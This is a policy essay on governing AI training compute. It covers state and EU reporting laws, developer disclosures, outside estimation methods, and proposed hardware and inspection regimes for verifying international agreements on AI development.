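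Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. They replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

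New York's RAISE Act still gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office within the department that will write the rules. The law firm Davis Polk reports that developers already have to file disclosures under the act, so the office could try to add training compute to them. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, but making one would still be quicker than passing a new law.

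California can't change its threshold as easily. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature then decides whether to change them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Algorithms are improving so quickly that the threshold could be well out of date by the time the legislature passes a new bill in response to a yearly recommendation.

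The department also has to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. At present they mostly can't. If a developer claims that its model took 9 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 doesn't require it to show its calculations. The law's special whistleblower protections are for employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster would know the compute total better than most of those employees, but might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

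### The European Union asks for the figure

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used in training, the training time and the model's energy consumption. The provider must give it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk.

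The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, provides a standard form for meeting the duty, with an entry for the total number of operations. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't include the form. Both companies still have the legal duty and must show in some other way that they have met it.

The act's introduction lists pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data among the activities companies should count toward the total. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate within 30% of the true figure. This is accurate enough to distinguish a frontier model from an ordinary one, but it leaves room for dispute near the threshold. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

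A provider must notify the Commission, without being asked, within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers usually know beforehand how large a run will be, so the Commission should often receive notice before training begins. If the two weeks began only when the model reached the threshold, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could be on day 17 of a 29-day run to 10^26 FLOP when the notice arrived.

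The EU's fines are also far larger. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a €600 million fine. The Commission can fine companies for giving false information as well as for failing to give any.

The main weakness of the EU AI Act's reporting rule is that it covers only models that companies put on the EU market. A developer in California that kept a model for its own research could argue that it had no duty to report the model to the European Commission. The public also can't see the training compute figures that developers report, so independent researchers can't compare them with their own estimates.

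### What companies publish by choice

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Other developers followed, including Anthropic and Google, whose 2025 documents for Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 did not give total training compute. Companies have been more open about models whose weights anyone can download.

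| Model | What the developer published | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | The total, plus 30.84 million H100-hours | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | About 3.0 × 10^24 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 2.1 million H100-hours | About 3.0 × 10^24 |

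Only Meta stated its model's total training compute, and the other figures are estimates that any reader can make from the published details. All four models are below SB 53's threshold of 10^26, and three are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the best public information is about models that these laws treat as less of a concern.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose, found in December 2025 that the average score had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year. Training compute was one of the subjects companies were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose a lot if it wants to, though IBM has less to lose because it doesn't compete at the frontier.

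Developers have some justification for keeping their training compute secret. Rivals can use a compute total to judge how efficient a developer's methods are, and a foreign government could use it to estimate how much it would need to spend to catch up. These are better arguments against publishing the figure than against giving it to a regulator in confidence.

### How outsiders estimate a missing figure

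If a developer discloses the size of its model and the amount of training text, outsiders can estimate the training compute, usually by counting six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Two of these operations run the model on the text, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, such as DeepSeek-V3, only the active ones count. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same as Meta's figure.

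If a developer reveals neither, outsiders have to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Llama 3.1 is also a good test of this method. Its 30.84 million H100-hours equal 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization, the estimate is 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 17% too high. The error comes mainly from the assumed utilization, because Meta published the chip-hours.

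Outsiders rarely have such precise information. They might have only satellite images of a building like those at Abilene, with room for about 127,000 H100-equivalents, and press reports suggesting that a developer used it to train one model for around two months.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 91,000 | 127,000 | 178,000 |
| Days of training | 30 | 60 | 90 |
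| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute | 7 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^26 |

The high estimate is almost ten times the low one, and the low one is under SB 53's threshold. The three assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller than this range suggests. But 8-bit arithmetic could double the total, and images can't show whether the developer used the whole building for one model. The estimate would justify questioning the company but wouldn't prove that it had broken a reporting rule.

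Outside estimates are much more useful to a regulator that already has the developer's own figure. If the developer reported 2 × 10^25 operations for this model, even the low estimate would be more than three times that figure, and the regulator could ask the cloud company for its billing records.

### Does one training figure still mean much?

Developers now get much of a model's ability from work done after the main training run. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because it had put more of its effort into later stages such as reinforcement learning.

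SB 53 partly answers this objection, because its total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model is over the threshold. But the law doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and might not count that compute in the smaller model's total. The EU's method is better here because it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

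Even a complete training total leaves out the compute used for inference. A model can often solve harder problems if it computes for longer before answering, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. For a government worried about automated AI research, the number of copies a company is running may matter more than the size of the training run that produced them.

Developers' disclosures also leave out experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and much less to the final training of the models it released. Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, these chips could perform 3.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, so a report of a single run of 10^26 operations would cover less than 3% of the total.

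Defenders of compute thresholds reasonably reply that a threshold only has to select the models whose capabilities testers should examine. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate the total before there is a model to test. But a threshold misses models that become dangerous below it, and it doesn't help a government learn how fast a company is automating its own research.

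That government would need a different report, and could ask each large developer for its total compute every quarter, divided into main training runs, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, experiments, internal use of finished models, and service to customers. Developers that rent their chips already pay for them by the hour, and their scheduling software should record which team used them. The categories would overlap, since reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference. A company could also label a training run as an experiment. The total would be harder to falsify because it would have to match the cloud companies' bills. Google owns its chips, so officials would need delivery records or inspections to check its total.

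### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord doesn't call for any of these disclosures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

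On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the deadlines concerns compute. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

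The auditors could still help with compute governance. An auditor who checks controls during training needs to know which runs are under way, and could confirm their size with little extra work. The companies would have to agree to this, and the auditor would need permission to tell the government. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI rent, haven't signed the Accord, so it gives auditors no right to see their records.

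Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes self-policing as one of the Accord's terms. However, according to the text, Congress might eventually turn the measures into law.

### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

Trump began trying to limit state AI laws before either the California or the New York law took effect. On December 11, 2025, he ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't overturn a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

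Members of Congress have proposed several versions of a national standard. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) cited California's law on training data summaries as one the draft would override. SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem to be others. The draft would replace those state laws with federal requirements for frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

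The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework introduced so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat more power.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that followed in July, would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. A developer that failed to file a report for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The bill would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against a developer if catastrophe were imminent, a power that neither state law provides. It also defines a measure of AI spending that includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Spending is easier to audit than computing operations, but it depends on chip prices and would make an inefficient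 developer look more advanced than it was.

Senate negotiators were working on another version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Blocking a release would not affect a model that a company trained for its own use.

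Supporters of a single standard argue that companies shouldn't face 50 conflicting sets of rules. For frontier developers, that problem is still small, because New York copied much of California's law and the two use the same compute and revenue thresholds. It could grow as other states act, as Illinois did when it passed a frontier safety bill in 2026.

Overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act would end their requirements for published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it would remove very little information about compute, because neither law requires developers to report compute totals. The main loss for compute governance would be New York's rule-writing office, and Congress could more than make up for that by requiring quarterly totals. Congress would also need to avoid a gap in reporting. If the override took effect the day the bill passed and the first federal reports were due a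 year later, developers would not have to report to either the states or the federal government during what may be the most important year.

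## What a full hardware-based verification regime would add

A law requiring American developers to report their compute would do little to reassure the Chinese government, which has no reason to trust either the companies or American officials. If the two countries agreed to limit AI training, each would want evidence that the other could not easily fake.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a design for overseeing work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Companies or governments would declare their large clusters and what they used them for. A verifier, which could be a rival government or an international body, would then check four claims:

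- The chips really did the declared work.
- The models, data and code meet the agreement's requirements, such as passing a safety test.
- The declared clusters did no other large job.
- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

The quick measures mainly cover how many chips there are, where they are and who rents them. A full regime would add much stronger evidence about what the chips computed. But a country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so even perfect monitoring of declared data centers would achieve little if the country could hide another one.

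### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. A complete version of any layer could support all four claims, so one layer might catch a cheat who had evaded another.

| Layer | What it measures | What it could prove | What is still missing | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The code and data the chip runs | How a model or an output was produced | Chips that a hostile state can't hack; software that recognizes disguised work | Slowest; may mean replacing chips |
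| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | That a cluster ran only the declared job | A way to identify the job from the traffic; suitable taps | Needs research; weaker versions fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors and reruns | Power use and other physical signals | That the declared work is real and accounts for most of the computing | Tests for faked records; accurate models of power use; tamper-proof enclosures | Needs research; fits existing chips |
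| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Any of the four claims, if enough people would speak up | No new technology | Short notice |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Any of the four claims, if liars give themselves away | No new technology | Short notice |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked files | Any of the four claims, even without cooperation | No new technology | Already under way |

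Baker and colleagues do not estimate how many years each layer would take. They expect states to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

#### Features inside the chip

Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. Confidential Computing encrypts a job while it runs, so a verifier could test a model without seeing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute has already used it to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

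These features need to be more secure for a verification regime than for ordinary customers, because the state that owns the chips may be the one trying to break them. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Many hardware flaws can't be patched once the chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A verifier might also distrust chips designed by the other country, and would then have to take random samples apart, layer by layer, to look for hidden functions.

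#### Network taps

A tap copies data as it travels through a cluster. Taps between individual chips would capture the most data, but engineers would have to redesign some of the fastest hardware in the data center to fit them. Taps between servers are easier to add but capture less. Even there, traffic of 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so each tap would have to keep random samples or process the data immediately.

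It is harder to determine from the samples whether the cluster ran only the declared program, a problem Baker and colleagues call unsolved. Encryption adds to the difficulty because the verifier's computers can read encrypted traffic only if the operator shares the keys.

#### Sensors and reruns

Sensors outside the chip can measure how long it was active and how much power it drew, but power draw is only a rough guide to how much useful computation the chip did. One method therefore compares the hours that chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken.

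Suppose a developer declares a 10^26 FLOP run, and meters show that its 100,000 H100s were busy for 36 days. At 40% utilization, the run needs only 29 days. The developer could have used the extra week for another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared training, or it may have achieved only 32% utilization. The verifier could narrow the uncertainty by studying the software, or by helping an honest developer run it more efficiently, but some margin for cheating would remain.

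The verifier also has to check that the declared run took place. The developer would save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model. The verifier would then repeat the training between randomly chosen pairs of checkpoints and compare the results. If the developer had invented 5% of 1,000 such segments, rerunning 60 of them would give a 96% chance of including at least one fake. Those 60 reruns would take about 17 days on 10,000 H100s.

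Random reruns are less likely to catch a developer who splices records of two genuine runs, because only the splices are false. Quick tests on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's weights, might expose the splices. Researchers have tried such defenses only in limited experiments. Honest reruns may also differ slightly from the original, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

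#### People

Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest regularly sending employees to an office that the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out.

A government could still cheat using only a small, loyal and closely watched team. AI that replaces researchers would make this easier, so the layers of verification that could start soonest might weaken just as the forecasts for 2027 came true. Builders, suppliers and maintenance workers would still know about a secret data center, though they might not know what it was for.

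### How long the parts would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) rates the feasibility of each mechanism it catalogues and estimates how many years each would take to design and put in place. The table shows a selection.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time | Does it need new AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year | No |
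| Inspectors who count chips and check their identities | High | Under 1 year | No |
| Cutting off a data center's power | High | Under 1 year | No |
| Limits on network speed between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | No |
| Joint monitoring of a site's perimeter and gates | High | Under 2 years | No |
| Comparing chip activity with recordings of approved work | High | Under 2 years | No |
| Sensors for chip activity | High | 1–3 years | No |
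| Rerunning parts of a declared training run | Medium | 1–5 years | Perhaps, for the trusted data center |
| Chips that can run models but are very inefficient at training them | Medium | 1–4 years | Yes |
| Secure processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip | Medium | 2–5 years | Depends on the design |

Scher and Thiergart's estimates are based on the assumption that governments act with the urgency the United States showed after the September 11 attacks. They describe the estimates as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means something still has to be invented, but fewer than 200 experts could probably do it in a year.

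Scher and Thiergart estimated that a way to check a chip's location by measuring signal delays would take two to four years, and Nvidia was demonstrating such a feature thirteen months later. But their estimate was for a version that could withstand an opponent with a state's resources and physical access to the chip, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia's software could do so. Commercial versions of other mechanisms may also arrive early, but a rival government would have good reason to wait for more secure ones.

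#### Limiting the network instead of watching the work

Limiting network speed is one of the most promising measures because inspectors would not need to see any code. An operator would divide its chips into small pods of perhaps 128. Chips within a pod could exchange data quickly, but the pod's connection to the outside would be slow. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment, and cameras would show whether anyone changed them.

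A slow connection is enough to run a finished text model, because only text enters and leaves the pod. A pod writing 100,000 tokens per second would send out less than one megabyte per second. Training one model across many pods, however, requires the pods to exchange parameter updates regularly. For a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 810 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, each exchange would take more than nine days, and a large training run needs thousands of them.

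Developers could compress the updates or exchange them less often, and researchers are getting better at both. The limit would also hinder legitimate work with images and video. Even so, the limit is much harder to evade than software that estimates from power use whether a chip is training.

#### A guard processor beside the chip

The secure processor in the last row belongs to a family of designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. The processor would sit beside the AI chip in an enclosure that disabled the chip if anyone broke in. It could record what was in the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicated with, or stop it from running without a license. An international authority could change the rules later without replacing the hardware.

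Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They estimate two to five years for the design as a whole, so if work started in December 2026, the devices would be ready between late 2028 and late 2031. Inspectors would also need temporary access to every chip, including undeclared ones.

### A draft agreement with much lower thresholds

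Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would use many of these mechanisms. Its thresholds are far below those in current laws. The right-hand column assumes 40% utilization.

| Provision | Threshold | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster comes under the agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building |
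| The authority monitors a training run | Above 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s for 18 days |
| Further training of an existing model is illegal | Above 10^23 FLOP | 16 H100s for 6 months |
| A new training run is illegal | Above 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s for 5 years |

At $2 per chip-hour, a training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b each took roughly three times that much compute, so the agreement would have banned all three. A limit this low leaves some room for algorithms to improve before developers can build something dangerous while staying under it. It also brings many universities and ordinary companies under an international authority.

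According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, only the draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, with cameras, sensors and reruns of computations to help establish what the chips were doing. If inspectors still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The authority would track new chips from the factory, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop production.

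Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for declared sites and new chips. Few companies can make advanced chips, and cutting the power works even if all the more sophisticated methods fail. They do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which could be the hardest part of putting foreign inspectors in every AI data center.

The regime's weakest point is existing chips that nobody declares. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly 1/600 of the power used by the smallest site that satellite analysts can reliably recognize, so the authority would depend on sales records, informants and honest declarations to find them.

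The low thresholds also make some quickly deployable methods less useful. A network-limited pod of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in seven and a half months, but would need more than 60 years to reach 10^26. Network limits could help two governments enforce a ban on frontier training soon, but enforcing the draft agreement would require much smaller pods or closer inspection.

### What could start with today's chips

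Inspectors could begin by counting chips and checking serial numbers against a registry. Cameras at the racks and gates would then show whether anyone moved chips between visits. Ansari notes that without such equipment, inspections take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to do some of this remotely. It classifies video inspections, in which an auditor on a call directs staff through the data center to the chips, as relatively established. A newer idea is to ask the owner, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips. An owner who had sold those chips to a smuggler would have trouble complying.

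If inspectors could also read an operator's code for a short time, they could make power readings far more reliable. They would record the power use of each of the operator's usual approved jobs as it ran. They would then compare later readings with these records and look at the code again only if the two differed. This would avoid much of the guesswork in identifying unfamiliar software from outside, but inspectors would need to be sure that the code they read was the code that ran.

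Switching machines off is the simplest method. Meters can show that a building is drawing too little power to run its chips, and inspectors can check its backup generators. If only some chips have to stop, a camera can show them stacked on a table instead of in racks. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 H100s costs their owner $4.8 million per day, so governments would probably use this method only in emergencies or for a short pause while inspectors settled a dispute.

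#### Prototypes in 2026

Researchers have begun testing devices for the regime, though mostly on very small systems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks whether the electrical current flowing into an H200 matches the work its operator has declared, which goes further than Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe. The recordings include training hidden inside periods when the chip was supposedly serving a finished model. A real inspector would face the same problem with 100,000 chips instead of one.

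*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would use network taps to capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, in a way both sides could trust. Engineers still have to show that such a device can keep up with a large cluster without slowing it down or leaking secrets.

In July 2026, employees of the main AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) argues that verification would let the two countries pace development without naively trusting each other. Amodo provided the instruments for the H200 experiment and has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

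Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally. Even the higher total, about $14 million, is about a tenth of the cost of renting H100s for one 10^26 FLOP training run.

### Access, secrecy, staff and a treaty

Access can often replace verification technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that the simplest way to learn whether chips are training a model is to read the code running on them. Governments could allow this as soon as they reached an agreement, but the code and model weights may be among their most valuable secrets.

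Baker and colleagues suggest using a computing center that neither side fully controls to check the secrets. The verifier would supply and guard the computers, so it could trust the results. The inspected country would supervise their use and control everything that left the building, which would ideally be only a pass or fail result. Such a center could use ordinary AI chips, but both sides would have to trust its software, guards and communications before they put a frontier model in it.

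An agreement to restrict AI research would require even more intrusive checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that would scan all prompts, tool use and model outputs for signs of prohibited research. Researchers could disguise their requests, much as users already trick chatbots into breaking their rules. The software would also miss research done on chips outside the monitoring system.

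Staff are another constraint. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would have filled about 200 sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. With 20 inspectors per site, the authority would need 4,000 people whom the host governments were willing to admit. Hardware security researchers are scarcer. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had only 100 to 200, including graduate students. Many already work for companies or agencies that a rival government would distrust.

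The governments would also have to agree on who inspects whom. The United States and China could inspect each other, which would be quicker to organize than a new international body. Baker and colleagues expect countries to trust a neutral body more, but it would lack the major powers' intelligence services. As an intermediate option, a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

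The treaty also has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. A run that took 36 days when it should have taken 29 may justify questions, but hardly sanctions. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, followed by a closer investigation and more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the country switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation.

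### Is there enough time?

Anthropic called for verification in June 2026 but warned that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build and that "We don't have that long." In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) sees another obstacle in China, which Anthropic's analysis never mentions and whose participation he considers essential and unlikely. He thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. He still favors trying, because he thinks the alternative is to accept whatever happens.

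*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) offers the most optimistic reply, concluding that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements. It estimates that, with a serious effort, governments could verify rules on AI development in data centers "within a few years". One scheme would require them to build special-purpose monitoring hardware and install it in data centers. The estimate is a good answer to anyone who expects decades of work, but a few years from December 2026 would still be too late under the AI Futures Project's forecast.

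The history of arms control is also somewhat more encouraging than Anthropic suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, and inspections began the following July, which shows that inspectors can begin work within months once governments agree on their access. But the two governments had spent years negotiating and had decades of experience with earlier agreements, so this is weak evidence that they could have done the same without that preparation.

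Anthropic also warns that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country that cheated during a pause could take the lead. This danger depends heavily on the compute threshold, since a few hundred chips in an ordinary building are enough for a 10^24 FLOP run but not for a frontier one. An essay in Lawfare reasonably concludes that verification is "possible, but it is not trivial".

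Governments could save time by choosing a rule that is easier to check. Checking a cap on how much compute each country owns requires declarations and a search for hidden clusters, but no evidence about what the chips are doing. Checking that every frontier model has passed a safety test requires evidence for all four claims. But the cap would restrict harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, so it suits an emergency better than a permanent agreement.

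The two governments could also start preparing before they have a treaty. If talks began in January 2027 and took a year, and preparation started only afterwards, mechanisms that take up to a year to prepare could arrive as late as January 2029. If the governments instead trained inspectors and tested cameras, meters and network limits during the talks, some of those checks could begin soon after they signed. FlexHEG work that started in January 2027 would produce a device in early 2029 at the earliest, even if the talks went quickly.

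## What the measures cover, tested on six situations

Each quick measure covers only part of the problem, so a government would need several at once. The table below tests each one, and a full verification regime, against the same six situations. It is based on the laws in force in early December 2026 and marks where officials would first have to ask for the evidence.

| Situation | First evidence | How soon | What would remain unknown | Who could stop it | What full verification would add |
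|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US developer trains on 100,000 H100s in its own data center | Satellite images of the site; for the run, a new Defense Production Act survey | Site: 8–16 months before it opens. Run: about 3 months after officials decide to ask | Whether the developer's answers are true | The developer; perhaps the president, under untested powers | Proof that the run matched the declaration |
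| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia | License applications under the November rule | Before new chips ship; by February 17, 2027 for chips already in use | What the company computes; any customer the operator hides | The operator; BIS, by refusing licenses; Malaysia | Evidence of what the chips compute |
| A Chinese developer trains on Huawei chips at home | Satellite images | Months before the site opens | The exact number of chips; whether a run takes place | The developer; the Chinese government | Chip counts and checks on training, if China agrees |
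| Someone runs an undeclared site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Satellite images, electricity bills or an informant | During construction, years later or never | The purpose, and how many similar sites exist | The government of the country it is in, once it knows | Tracking of new chips, but little on chips already hidden |
| A developer spreads one run over several sites | The developer's report, or records that the sites' owners compare | Within about 3 months, if officials require either | Which sites worked together | The developer; the sites' owners, if they all act | Network monitors at every declared site |
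| A developer uses most of its compute for research and inference | Cloud companies' bills, if officials ask for them | Weeks | How much compute goes to automated research, and with what results | The developer; its cloud suppliers | A split between training and inference, but not what the inference is for |

### Developers that train at home on their own chips

A US developer and a Chinese developer that each train in their own country on their own chips look much alike to an outsider. Satellite images would show either site months before it opened, and neither developer depends on a cloud company that could report the training run or cut it off.

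The US government could send the American developer a mandatory survey, as BIS did 88 days after Biden's 2023 order, if the Defense Production Act is still in force. California's and New York's laws would not reveal the model's training compute, because neither requires developers to report it. The European Commission would receive a notice if the model was intended for the European market.

An American survey would not cover a developer in Inner Mongolia, and controls on Nvidia's chips don't restrict a cluster of Huawei chips. The remaining measure is to estimate the cluster's computing capacity from images. Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei's Horinger site had 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so a 10^26 FLOP run there could take 3 to 11 weeks. The images would not show whether such a run had taken place.

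Other governments have more influence over China's next clusters than over its existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Limits on those sales could slow Huawei's production over several years, but they can't interrupt a run that uses chips Huawei has already delivered.

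### Rented chips in Malaysia

Five thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 79 million, more than six times the limit in the November rule. In 19 days, they could supply as much compute as it took to train DeepSeek-V3, though a training run of 10^26 operations would take them 19 months.

BIS should learn of the arrangement when the operator or its supplier applies for a license. None of the other measures in force would identify the customer. Location software would confirm that the chips were in Malaysia, and a satellite image would show a building of about 5 MW but not who was using it. If the operator lied and already had all the chips it needed, BIS would probably have to rely on an informant or a long investigation. The Megaspeed case, which began in 2024, shows how slow such an investigation can be.

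Once officials know about the rental, it is the easiest of the six situations to stop, because someone other than the customer controls the chips. The operator can close the account within hours, and BIS can refuse to license its next order.

### A site that nobody declared

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is about the smallest that satellite analysts can reliably recognize. It could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 29 days.

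Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for, which would fill at most about 100 hidden sites of this size. The true number of sites is almost certainly much lower, since many of the chips probably belong to small companies and universities whose purchases nobody has traced.

A government could search for the site in its own territory by combining Nvidia's sales records, building permits and electricity bills, any of which might expose the site. In a rival's territory, it would rely on satellites and spies. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to enter the airspace and, like satellites, show only the outside of the building.

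Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that finding hidden capacity becomes impossible first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can monitor known chips and track new ones however little compute a violation needs, but they would have to search many more buildings to find smaller sites. A full regime could therefore stop hidden sites from getting new chips and still fail to find the hidden sites that already exist.

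### One run on several sites

Spreading a training run over several sites used to be impractical because the chips had to stay almost perfectly synchronized. A family of methods called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") relaxes this requirement. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites only occasionally combine their updates.

Google DeepMind published a more flexible version, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), in April 2026. According to Vucense, the company used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods.

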